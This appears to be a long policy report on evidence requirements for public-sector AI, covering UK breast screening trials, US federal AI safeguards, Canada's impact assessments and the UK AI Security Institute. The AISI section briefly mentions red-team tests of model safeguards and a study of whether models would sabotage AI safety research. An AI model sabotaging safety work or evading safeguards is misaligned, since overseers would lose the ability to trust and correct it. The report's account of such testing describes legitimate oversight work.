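In 2021 the UK National Screening Committee, a group of scientists and clinicians, concluded that the evidence for using AI in breast screening was too weak. It made this judgment before the National Health Service (NHS) had adopted the technology, whereas Dutch auditors usually examine an algorithm after an agency has used it for years. AI has since done well in a large Swedish trial, so this is a good case for asking what is lost by refusing a technology that later turns out to work.

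### The committee's place in government

The UK National Screening Committee has advised ministers and the NHS in all four UK countries since 1996 on screening, which means testing people who have no symptoms. According to its *UK NSC code of practice*, it answers to the four chief medical officers, the governments' most senior doctors, who agree its work plan each year. The code came out of reforms that followed a 2014 parliamentary inquiry. Those reforms also made it a formal scientific advisory committee, according to PHE Screening's *Listening to what people think of the UK National Screening Committee* (2015).

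The UK National Screening Committee has also kept its experts. A radiologist chairs its standing group on adult screening, which includes a breast screening nurse, GPs, a geneticist and an AI specialist. The committee was recruiting again in 2026. Its *UK NSC candidate information pack* (2026) lists advice on changes to existing programmes among members' duties, so AI in breast screening falls within the committee's remit.

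The committee judges a screening programme by commissioning a review of the research, consulting on it and comparing the evidence with published criteria. Broadly, a programme has to do more good than harm at a reasonable cost. The committee often advises against screening. For years it has advised against offering every man a blood test for prostate cancer, because the test misses some dangerous cancers and leads doctors to treat many harmless ones. It has also advised against screening all women for ovarian cancer, because trials have not shown that this prevents deaths.

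The committee has no power to stop anything. Ministers decide, but they normally follow its advice.

### How people read mammograms, and what AI could do

The NHS invites women aged 50 to 71 for a mammogram, a breast X-ray, every three years. Two specialists read each one, and if they disagree, colleagues make the decision in a step called arbitration. The NHS recalls women with suspicious images for further tests. Fewer than 1% of the images show signs of cancer, so the work is repetitive. The UK is also short of radiologists.

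Screening programmes miss 15–35% of cancers, according to the review that the committee commissioned, *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021). Some are invisible on the image, and readers overlook others. Cancers found between two screening appointments, called interval cancers, tend to be more dangerous than those found by screening.

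Finding more cancers is not always a benefit. Autopsy studies suggest that about 4% of women die with a breast cancer that did not kill them. If AI is especially good at spotting these harmless cancers, it will increase overdiagnosis, and more women will have surgery they do not need. The committee therefore had to consider which cancers AI found as well as how many.

It also had to consider where AI would fit:

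| Use of AI | What AI does | Studies in the 2021 review |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a reader | Gives one or both of the readings | 5 |
| Aiding a reader | Rates suspicious areas for the person reading | 3, all in laboratories |
| Sorting beforehand | Picks out low-risk images that need less reading, or none | 4 |
| Checking afterwards | Looks again at images that both readers cleared | 1, which also tested sorting |

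### What the 2021 review found

Freeman and six colleagues at the University of Warwick found 12 studies covering 131,822 women. Three of the studies compared AI with radiologists' actual decisions for 79,910 women. Of the 36 AI systems in these three studies, 34 were less accurate than one radiologist, and all were less accurate than two radiologists deciding together.

Sensitivity is the share of cancers a reader finds, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader correctly clears. In the largest study, of 68,008 Swedish women, the researchers set the best AI system to match two radiologists' sensitivity of 83.9%. Its specificity was then 81.2%, compared with 98.5% for the radiologists.

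That gap matters because cancer is rare. About 110 in every 10,000 women in the study had it. Both the radiologists and the AI would find about 92 of those cancers, but the radiologists would also flag about 150 healthy women and the AI about 1,860. A woman flagged by the radiologists would have a 38% chance of having cancer, compared with 5% for a woman flagged by the AI.

The count of 34 out of 36 makes AI look worse than it was, because 31 of the systems were entries in a single competition. A second Swedish study tested three commercial products, and one found more cancers than the first radiologist (81.9% against 77.4%) at the same specificity. But the researchers did not name the products, so the NHS could not have known which one to buy.

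In five small studies, all five AI systems tested outperformed a single radiologist. But the radiologists were reading in a laboratory, and nearly half of the 1,086 women had cancer. Freeman and colleagues gave these results little weight because radiologists read differently when they know their readings won't affect anyone's treatment.

The studies had other flaws:

- None had tested AI on women as they came for screening, and none came from the UK.
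- Only one had fixed in advance the score at which the AI would flag an image. The others could pick a cut-off that suited their own data.
- Seven followed women with clear results for less than two years, so some missed cancers would not have appeared yet.
- The original radiologists had decided who got a biopsy. If the AI flagged a woman they had cleared, nobody had checked her at the time.

The last flaw can make AI look worse than it is, because flagging a real cancer that surfaced after the study ended would count as a false positive. But it cannot explain the largest gap, where the AI wrongly flagged 17 more women in every 100 than the radiologists did, because far fewer women than that have an undiscovered cancer.

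### The advice to wait

The UK National Screening Committee's *Evidence summary on the use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis* (November 2021) stated that the committee did not recommend AI in the breast screening programme. AI might reduce or increase staff workload, missed cancers and unnecessary recalls. Nobody knew how the people reading mammograms would behave alongside it, or how well it worked for women of different ethnic groups. The paper suggested another review in one to three years.

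This advice was negative but very mild. Warwick had carried out an exploratory review to prepare the committee for a future proposal, and nobody had yet made one.

The committee had emailed 58 organisations and individuals for comments, and eight replied. Hologic, which makes mammography equipment, accepted that the lack of British data ruled out using AI immediately, but argued that the shortage of radiologists meant the NHS could not rely on "business as usual". It proposed introducing AI gradually, starting with systems that sort women into those who may need further investigation and those who can go back to routine screening. The committee replied that each use of AI raised different problems, which studies had to address before the NHS started using it.

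A radiologist at the Royal Marsden, a cancer hospital, made a better objection. He agreed that the NHS needed prospective studies, which test AI on new patients, but argued that researchers can tell more reliably which old images were normal, because they can check which women developed cancer over the next three years. The committee answered that this still leaves out the women whom only the AI flags, because without a biopsy at the time, researchers cannot tell whether the AI had found a dangerous cancer, a harmless one or nothing.

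The committee was independent of the companies but less independent of its reviewers. NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the NHS, notes on its *Expert commentators* page that Sian Taylor-Phillips, the review's senior author, was an unpaid member of the committee's AI task group. Her university now helps to run the British trial that the review called for. Researchers have an interest in concluding that more research is necessary, but anyone could check the flaws in the published studies, and the companies and hospitals that replied accepted most of the methods.

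### The Swedish trial

The best evidence since then comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases*. This was more cautious than Hologic's proposal because a radiologist still read the low-risk images.

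Earlier results had shown 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers found, according to ICT Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). The remaining question was whether AI-supported screening would also leave fewer cancers to appear later. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the answer with their colleagues in January 2026:

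| Result | Double reading | Reading with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women (calculated) | about 5.0 | about 6.4 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | about 80% (calculated) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The calculated figures come from the published ones. If screening found 73.8% of cancers and 1.76 per 1,000 appeared later, it found about 5.0 per 1,000. A 29% increase brings that to about 6.4 per 1,000.

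The trial aimed to show that AI was no worse than double reading, and it did. Gommers and colleagues concluded that AI support "may be considered for implementation in clinical practice". A press summary, ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, went further and said that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates amount to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 with double reading, a difference that could easily be chance.

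The trial also leaves open the question of overdiagnosis. AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared in the following two years, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms in that time. Some would have become dangerous later, and the purpose of screening is to find those early, but others might never have done any harm. Separating the two will take longer follow-up.

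### The British trial and the committee's position in 2026

The UK National Screening Committee (2023) helped to produce the evidence it had asked for by sponsoring a call in May 2023 for researchers to lead a prospective study of AI in breast screening. The call resulted in EDITH, a trial led by the universities of Cambridge and Warwick.

The UK government announced the EDITH trial in February 2025 in *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that 30 sites would test five AI platforms from that April. Recruitment did not begin until November 2026, at Cambridge.

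The trial is due to include 660,000 women in three groups and will compare human readers working with AI against human readers alone. According to the University of Warwick, a person will read every image, and people will still settle disagreements. The main measures are how many cancers readers find and how many women they recall. Researchers will then follow the women for another four years to see who develops cancer. If recruitment takes three years, as CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports, follow-up will end in about 2033.

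British evidence has improved. *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases* (Pickover, 2026) reports that in a study called GEMINI, AI increased detection by 10.4% and cut reading work by about a third. The researchers compared 17 ways of using AI. The best combination used AI to replace one of the two readers and as an extra check, and did not recall more women, according to Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. A separate NHS study of more than 175,000 women found Google's system about as accurate as radiologists, and sometimes better, according to ICT Health's *AI matches radiologists in breast cancer screening study* (2026).

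The committee still did not recommend AI in the NHS programme in 2026, according to Clarisse de Vries, one of the GEMINI researchers. When EDITH began recruiting, Cambridge University said that the NHS would change how it reads mammograms only if AI proved as safe and effective as current practice, according to 张's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026).

### What waiting cost and what it avoided

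The usual objection to refusing a technology is that people pay for the delay if it turns out to work. About 2.1 million women a year attend breast screening in the UK, and screening prevents about 1,300 deaths a year, so even a small improvement could save lives. The Swedish and earlier results give a rough idea of what AI might have done in one year of British screening:

| If the NHS had used AI that performed like... | Effect in a year |
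|---|---|
| the system in MASAI | About 3,000 more cancers found at screening |
| | About 440 fewer interval cancers, though possibly no change |
| | About 1.8 million fewer readings, out of 4.2 million |
| the best competition entry in the 2021 review, replacing one reader | About 180,000 more false alarms for colleagues to settle |
| the sorting systems in the 2021 review, with nobody reading about half of the images | Up to 2,000 cancers missed that readers would have found |

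The last figure is based on the assumption that screening finds about a third of the 59,000 breast cancers diagnosed in the UK each year, as reported in *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. In three of the 2021 studies, AI that cleared about half of the women missed 10%, 4% and none of the cancers that radiologists had found.

Deaths are harder to estimate because the Swedish results do not include them. If AI raised sensitivity from 73.8% to about 80% and deaths prevented rose in proportion, it would prevent roughly 120 more deaths a year. This estimate is probably too high, because treating harmless cancers prevents no deaths. It also assumes that the Swedish results would apply in Britain, where women are screened every three years, whereas the trial counted interval cancers for only two.

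On these figures, five years of waiting since 2021 would have led to up to about 600 more deaths, most of them in later years. But the NHS could have prevented those deaths only by choosing a system as good as the Swedish one in 2021, when the published evidence was not enough to identify one. It might just as easily have chosen a system that swamped radiologists with false alarms, or one that missed cancers they would have caught. The committee's advice was right given what was known at the time.

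The delay since then is harder to defend. Sweden had published its first results by 2023, the year the committee sponsored the British study. EDITH's start has slipped from April 2025 to November 2026, a delay the evidence requirement did not make necessary. If the trial succeeds and the NHS adopts AI that much later, the slip alone could lead to about 190 additional deaths.

The case for adopting AI now, without waiting for EDITH, is stronger than it was in 2021. The NHS could copy the Swedish arrangement, keep a person reading every image and monitor the results. But EDITH will show whether AI works with British readers and screening intervals, and how five products compare. If the NHS adopted AI everywhere first, the trial would lose its comparison group of women screened without AI. One compromise would be to set a date for the committee to review EDITH's early results on detection and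 recall, instead of waiting until 2033 for the remaining results.

AI would save a limited amount of staff time. If there were 1.8 million fewer readings a year, specialists would save about 30,000 hours for every minute that a reading takes. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that AI will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

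### Why evidence gates are easier in health care

An evidence gate needs a measure of success that both sides accept. In breast screening, doctors, companies and patients broadly agree that a good system misses few dangerous cancers and recalls few healthy women, though they may disagree about how much overdiagnosis to tolerate. By contrast, Austria's employment service and its critics disagreed about whether a forecast of job prospects was the right thing to measure.

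Researchers also need to find out whether each judgement was correct. A dangerous cancer that a reader misses is usually found eventually, and cancer registries record it. The Home Office has no comparable way to learn the true age of a teenager who has no documents. Rotterdam's fraud records partly reflected whom investigators had suspected.

Medicine has a long tradition of randomised trials, and the NHS has a research institute to pay for them. The NHS can also wait for evidence without leaving women unscreened, because it already has a working service with two human readers, whose accuracy researchers have measured. An agency with a poor existing method has a stronger argument for trying something new, but also a greater need to compare the two.

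The NHS is in effect the only buyer for breast screening on this scale, so a company that wants to sell to the programme has to meet the standard and cannot seek an easier decision from another hospital. Welfare software is different because each city can buy or build its own. The US government has tried to solve this problem by setting minimum safeguards for AI across its agencies.

Other public bodies can still run smaller tests before deciding whether to use an AI system. Amsterdam piloted its fraud model and had an answer within months. The EDITH trial has a budget of at least £10 million and will take far longer, because a missed cancer may take years to appear.

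## The US federal rule to stop using AI that fails minimum safeguards

In March 2024 the White House told US federal agencies to stop using AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety unless it met minimum safeguards. The UK's screening committee held back AI in one health programme until there was better evidence. The American rule tries to do something similar for almost the whole federal government, but each agency, rather than a committee, decides whether its own systems meet the safeguards.

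The rule comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management. The Biden administration issued it in a memorandum numbered M-24-10 and titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced that memorandum with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which keeps the duty to stop and most of the safeguards. Both memoranda exempt the intelligence agencies.

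### How the rule works

Each agency publishes a yearly inventory of its AI uses and identifies those that could do serious harm. OMB now calls these uses "high-impact"; in 2024 it called them "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting". A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights, their safety or their access to services. OMB presumes that certain uses meet this test, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and screening job applicants.

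Before an agency uses a high-impact system, it must test it and write an impact assessment covering the expected benefits, the quality of the data and possible harm to people. Someone who did not help develop the system must review it. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who use it, keep it under human oversight and give people a chance to appeal. If a high-impact use lacks any of these safeguards, the agency must stop it or formally waive the missing safeguard. It may waive a safeguard only if that safeguard would increase the overall risk or get in the way of critical work.

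| Decision | 2024 rule | 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a use on OMB's list is exempt | The agency's chief AI officer, who must report it to OMB within 30 days | An "appropriate agency official", who must notify the chief AI officer |
| Whether the evidence is good enough | An agency office or official not directly involved in developing the system | An agency official, after a reviewer inside the agency has commented |
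| Whether to waive a safeguard | The chief AI officer, who must report it to OMB | The same |
| Whether to allow more time | OMB, for up to a year | Nobody, but every agency got a new deadline of 3 April 2026 |

The 2024 version told agencies not to use a system if testing failed to show that it would achieve its expected benefits, or if those benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks. Under the 2025 version, agencies must still test a system and compare it with their existing process, but OMB no longer tells them to reject one whose benefits are too small. OMB also dropped the duties to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, to let them choose a human instead. Neither version sets an error rate that would rule a system out.

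Outsiders have little power to enforce the rule. OMB wrote that the 2025 memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person wrongly flagged by an agency's software probably cannot ask a court to enforce it. Austria's data protection authority could prohibit the job-seeker scoring system, but neither American memorandum gives an independent regulator that power.

### Agencies as judges of their own systems

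There is a practical case for letting agencies assess their own AI uses. Agencies reported thousands of uses in 2025, and no central office could know how staff use each one. Each agency can see its own data and knows what happened to the people it made decisions about. It also has lawyers and privacy officers who can object.

In *AI at DHS* (Hysen 2024), Eric Hysen, then chief AI officer at the Department of Homeland Security, described in December 2024 how his department applied the rule. Officials in each part of the department reviewed their AI with lawyers and specialists. The department's information, privacy and civil rights offices then checked the results, and Hysen made the final decisions.

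That review found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had been using Hurricane Score since 2019 without testing it enough for bias. The model estimates how likely people are to break the terms of their release from immigration detention. Hysen's team compared its scores with records of who had absconded, and found that accuracy did not vary meaningfully by age, gender or country of origin. Hysen then let ICE keep using it. His account gives no figure for the model's accuracy, so the scores could be equally poor for every group.

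The chief AI officer's job has since become harder to reconcile with refusing a system. The 2025 memorandum makes the same person responsible for promoting AI and overseeing the safeguards, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". OMB also encourages agencies to let the official accountable for the results of an AI use accept its risks. That official understands the use well but has an interest in continuing it. The independent reviewer works for the same agency and can raise concerns, but the memorandum does not give the reviewer a veto.

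### Which uses escape the safeguards

An agency can exempt a use on OMB's list by deciding that the AI only informs a human decision and is not "a principal basis" for it. Just Security, a legal website, argued that on a plain reading AI is a principal basis if it is an important factor, and that Homeland Security applied the test more narrowly. OMB has since narrowed the list. In 2024 it covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, but now it covers only AI that is a principal basis for one, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank Brookings.

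Hysen exempted 27 uses in 2024. One was a network of border surveillance towers whose software works out whether a distant object is a person. He reasoned that a border agent looks at every alert before anyone acts, but he still told the border agency to meet the safeguards because the public was so interested in the towers. In the 2025 inventory, agencies across the government exempted 110 uses that OMB had presumed to be high-impact, about one for every four that they classed as high-impact.

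Many of these exemptions may be right, but the test is hard to apply because most of the important AI in government advises a person rather than making the decision itself. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, who contributed to the Biden administration's AI policies, said it would be much easier to decide whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Austria's highest administrative court faced the same difficulty when it had to decide how much weight a score needs before it counts as the decision.

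In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably does not count as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Yet OMB's list includes pre-employment screening.

The rule does not cover some other systems because OMB's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. ICE's Risk Classification Assessment recommends whether to detain someone after an immigration arrest. Hysen concluded that it fell outside the rule because it automatically applied ICE's existing rules and did not learn from data. Australia's robodebt scheme, which relied on a fixed calculation, would probably have fallen outside the rule too, although being wrongly flagged is no less harmful when the method is simple.

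### The first deadline, December 2024

Agencies had to meet the safeguards by 1 December 2024, but by the middle of that month OMB had extended the deadline by up to a year for 206 (91%) of the 227 rights- or safety-impacting uses that agencies had identified. According to the federal Chief Information Officers Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, agencies most often needed the time to arrange independent evaluations, reduce newly discovered risks and finish impact assessments.

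OMB also considered whether switching a system off would interrupt critical services. This concern was reasonable, but it shows a weakness in applying an evidence requirement to systems already in use. Breast screening could continue without AI while researchers ran trials, but a federal office that had already built its work around an AI tool might have had nothing ready to replace it.

Homeland Security did better than most agencies. It reported that 24 of its 29 deployed high-impact uses already complied, and OMB gave it more time for the other five, partly to get information from vendors about their data and accuracy. By the end of 2024 the department had also shut down a system that looked for signs of fraud in the text of asylum claims and another that predicted whether officials would approve Form I-539 applications, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis of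 the US Department of Homeland Security*. The timing fits the deadline, but the rule may not have caused either decision.

The extensions would have run out by December 2025, but by then the new memorandum had moved the deadline to April 2026. A system that failed to comply in 2024 could therefore stay in use for another 16 months.

### What the inventories count

| | December 2024 | January 2025 | 2025 inventory |
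|---|---|---|---|
| AI uses reported | 1,757 | 2,133 | 3,611 |
| Rights- or safety-impacting, later high-impact | 227 | 351 | 445 |
| Share of all uses | 13% | 16% | 12% |

The first two columns both describe the 2024 inventory because agencies' totals kept changing after its first release. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) finds growth of 105% from the earlier 2024 total. Measured from the total in OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), growth was 69%. Some of the growth reflects only better reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mostly because it began to include research projects.

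Agencies also reclassified systems under the new rule. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two inventories. Of those that had been labeled rights- or safety-impacting, 175 kept the stricter label and 32 lost it. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, among them machine learning that helps FBI offices decide which threats to look at first. Eight other uses gained the stricter label.

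Brookings also found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. An agency may have tested a system without reporting it, so the figure measures disclosure, not how many systems were unsafe. But the public cannot tell which agencies did the testing.

### The April 2026 deadline

FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done by 3 April 2026. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports these results:

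| Agency | What happened to its high-impact uses |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on the safeguards for 90 deployed uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Told FedScoop it had paused or ended any use that fell short, without naming one |
| NASA | Told FedScoop it had removed uses that fell short, but had not finished the independent review of its one remaining high-impact use |
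| State | Retired one, and gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled one as not high-impact, and had not met every requirement for another |
| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed uses as not high-impact |
| General Services Administration | Ended none, and did not sort its uses by risk |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health, Justice, Homeland Security | Had not published an update |

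Some of the relabelling looks sensible. The Energy Department's two uses were versions of Copilot, Microsoft's general office assistant, at one laboratory. The department also issued one of the few waivers FedScoop found, which excused a document search tool at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from independent review, although the department did not class the tool as high-impact. Agencies had little need for waivers when they could relabel a use instead.

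Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in late July, almost four months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes several unexplained changes. ICE moved a tool that reads licence plates back to the pilot stage, although the department had said it became operational in September 2025. OMB exempts small, short pilots from the safeguards if the chief AI officer approves them. The border agency reclassified an identity system for travellers as not high-impact and deleted what it had published about the safeguards.

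ICE also retired Hurricane Score and a CV-screening tool that it had introduced only that January. The department did not link either decision to the rule. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the score had not helped ICE as intended. If so, the 2024 review had approved a system that met the review's own test of fairness but was not very useful.

Labor and NASA came closest to confirming that the rule had ended a use of AI, but neither named the system. About 9% of the uses in the 2025 inventory had been retired, but agencies retire software for many reasons, including cost. The rule may also have led officials to drop weak projects before anyone listed them. The rule's best-documented effect is that it made Homeland Security test Hurricane Score for bias.

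### What the auditors found

Inspectors general, who audit departments from the inside but publish their findings, found that agencies had not met all their requirements. The Agriculture Department's inspector general concluded in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) that the department had not fully implemented the required controls. The department had missed OMB's April deadline for high-impact systems and an earlier one for a generative AI policy, according to FEDmanager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*. It accepted all four of the inspector general's recommendations.

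Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department had not done enough to show that its AI met the requirements or how it tested for effects on privacy and civil rights. Lawfare, a legal analysis site, concluded that testing meant to happen before deployment seemed to have become a formality carried out at the same time.

The Government Accountability Office reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the Small Business Administration (SBA) had not consistently published its AI uses. The SBA had told the public that it had no high-impact uses, a claim that is hard to check without a complete inventory.

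These audits dealt with controls, records and reporting. None of these findings says how often a particular system was wrong.

### The loss of technical staff

Agencies need people who understand AI to judge it, and the government lost some of its best-known technical teams in early 2025. The US Digital Service was a White House unit of engineers and designers who repaired failing government websites and services. On his first day back in office, Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service and made it the base for Elon Musk's cost-cutting project. The renamed unit dismissed about 40 people in February, and 21 more resigned together in protest. On 1 March the General Services Administration closed 18F, a unit of fewer than 100 people that helped agencies build and buy software.

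Neither team had the job of enforcing OMB's safeguards, but agencies could call on them for engineers who did not work for a vendor. Brookings found that contractors had worked on 72% of the AI uses in full operation for which agencies gave this information. An agency without its own engineers has to rely on the vendor's account of whether the product works, as the Dutch identity data office did with its passport photograph checker.

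The government was also losing, or at risk of losing, people it had recently hired. The Biden administration expected to recruit about 250 AI specialists by summer 2024 and planned to add 500 more by September 2025. Managers can dismiss new federal employees more easily during their probationary period, which can last up to three years. When the Trump administration cut the workforce in early 2025, many of the AI recruits had been in their jobs for less than a year. Brookings could not establish how many left.

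In 2024, agencies posted 318 technical vacancies that mentioned AI skills. From the start of 2025 to April 2026, they posted only 160 full-time ones that required AI expertise, though the two counts may not be exactly comparable. The administration has started a US Tech Force to bring in specialists for two years at a time. This helps with building systems but is less suited to monitoring them for a decade.

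OMB had already granted 206 extensions before the cuts, so the cuts do not explain why agencies first struggled with the rule. They probably made it harder to catch up. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, warned that agencies with little money or technical capacity may struggle to build the safeguards, including some agencies whose tools most affect people on low incomes. In October 2026, an IT official at the Agriculture Department said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Human oversight is one of the safeguards OMB requires for high-impact uses.

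### Canada's scored assessment and peer review

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, gives departments less discretion than the US rule does. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the Canadian civil service, wrote it for systems that make or assist with administrative decisions. It covers software that follows fixed rules as well as machine learning, so it would apply to a Canadian equivalent of ICE's Risk Classification Assessment even if that system did not count as AI.

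A department has to complete a questionnaire about the system, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers produce a score that places the system on one of four levels, from level I for decisions with brief and easily reversible effects to level IV for those with severe and permanent ones. At least one qualified expert has to review the system at levels II and III, and two at level IV. Experts may come from a university, a non-profit group, a government body or a contractor. The department's most senior official must approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board must approve a level IV system.

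American agencies have no equivalent of that last step, in which someone outside the department decides. Critics can also dispute specific items in a published questionnaire, whereas with "a principal basis" they have to argue about what the phrase means. But Canadian departments answer the questions themselves, so a department that underrates its system can avoid the stricter levels. The directive also originally excluded systems from before April 2020.

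No system is publicly known to have stopped because of the directive. The directive could still have prevented some, since a department that gets a high score or a critical review can redesign or abandon its plan. Departments must publish the assessment before they use a system, so a plan abandoned earlier may leave no public trace.

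## The UK AI Security Institute: testing models without power to stop them

The American safeguards cover what federal agencies do with AI, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the underlying models, often before release. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg has described AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. But AISI cannot make a company hand over a model, and when Parliament asked how the government could block a dangerous one, the minister did not name a power to do so.

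### Money, staff and the 2025 change of name

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that they told him AI's abilities were accelerating. He announced the institute that November, and it now tests those companies' models.

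The institute began as a directorate of the science and technology ministry. It now belongs to the Cabinet Office, though its website still named the ministry in November 2026. It has no statute of its own, so ministers could reorganise or close it without asking Parliament, as the Home Office did with its age committee. It also serves a government that wants to attract AI investment. In June 2026 a minister praised the institute's work to the House of Lords, then immediately turned to £1.6 billion of public money for British AI.

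Besides its budget of £66 million a year, AISI says it has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion and more than £15 million to give to outside researchers. In November 2026 the government announced another £500 million for several purposes, including tests of frontier AI, but did not say how much AISI would get.

Several of AISI's leaders used to work for the companies it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. People with this background know where a model is likely to be weak, but some may hope to return to the industry. Leung has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser, which helps AISI's findings reach the top of government quickly but makes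 it harder to separate testing from policymaking.

AISI's job advertisements in 2025 offered technical staff packages of up to about £145,000, roughly half of which was a special allowance on top of the ordinary civil service salary. That is high for a British official but less than a senior researcher would typically earn at a leading AI company.

When the institute's name changed from "Safety" to "Security" in 2025, its new remit stressed weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The remit still included the concern that people might lose control of AI. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary at the time, told Parliament that the risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misused them.

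### How AISI tests a model

Companies that agree to a test give AISI access to a model before its release, and sometimes information about how they developed it. AISI's staff then try to find out what the model can do, whether its safeguards hold, and how it behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm.

Testers measure a dangerous ability by setting the model increasingly difficult tasks and recording how far it gets. In cybersecurity, these range from single exercises to simulated attacks with many steps. AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it tested in spring 2026, was the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks. Specialists test safeguards by trying to get the model to help with requests it should refuse. They test behaviour by watching for actions the developer did not intend. In one such study, AISI examined whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

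AISI gives the developer its findings and recommends ways to reduce the risks. The developer decides how to respond. AISI also briefs government departments and publishes some results, a report on trends, and much of its testing software.

The AI Security Institute says its work is too sensitive for it to disclose the full scope of its methods. Secrecy makes sense for a list of ways to defeat a model's safeguards, but it also prevents outsiders from fully checking the tests. Testers in different countries also use different methods, and Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that some people therefore think nobody should use such tests to declare a model safe or unsafe.

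### What the tests have changed

The best evidence that AISI makes a difference is that developers have repaired weaknesses it found. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told the UK Parliament that AISI had identified "a large number of AI model vulnerabilities" and that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with them before release. In June another minister told the Lords that AISI was one of a few organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and had used that access to identify risks.

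Neither minister gave a count or an example, so it is hard to tell how serious the weaknesses were or whether the companies would have found them anyway. Still, the companies have reasons to act on this kind of advice, because fixing a weakness before release is much easier than dealing with a public failure, and it lets the release go ahead.

AISI is not publicly known to have advised any company against releasing a model. It may have done so privately, but release decisions have never been its job. The UK National Screening Committee, by contrast, exists to make recommendations, and often recommends against screening programmes.

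AISI can also test only the models that companies give it. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. An official told Politico that this was "because they're American companies". Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it offered only to American organisations, and said it was working with the US government to widen access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, faced questions in the Commons about one of the withheld models.

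AISI still had access to some new models after the White House's request, and by late November it was reporting results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But two companies and a foreign government had shown that they could decide what a British public body could examine.

### What the government could do about a weapons risk

In January 2026 Narayan had to answer a question about what the government could do to delay or prohibit a frontier model's release if AISI judged that the model posed a serious risk of helping people to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

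Narayan told the UK Parliament that the government believed in regulating AI "at the point of use". He cited the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, and said that other legislation protected people against chemical and biological incidents. He added that AISI worked with the companies to develop ways of reducing risks.
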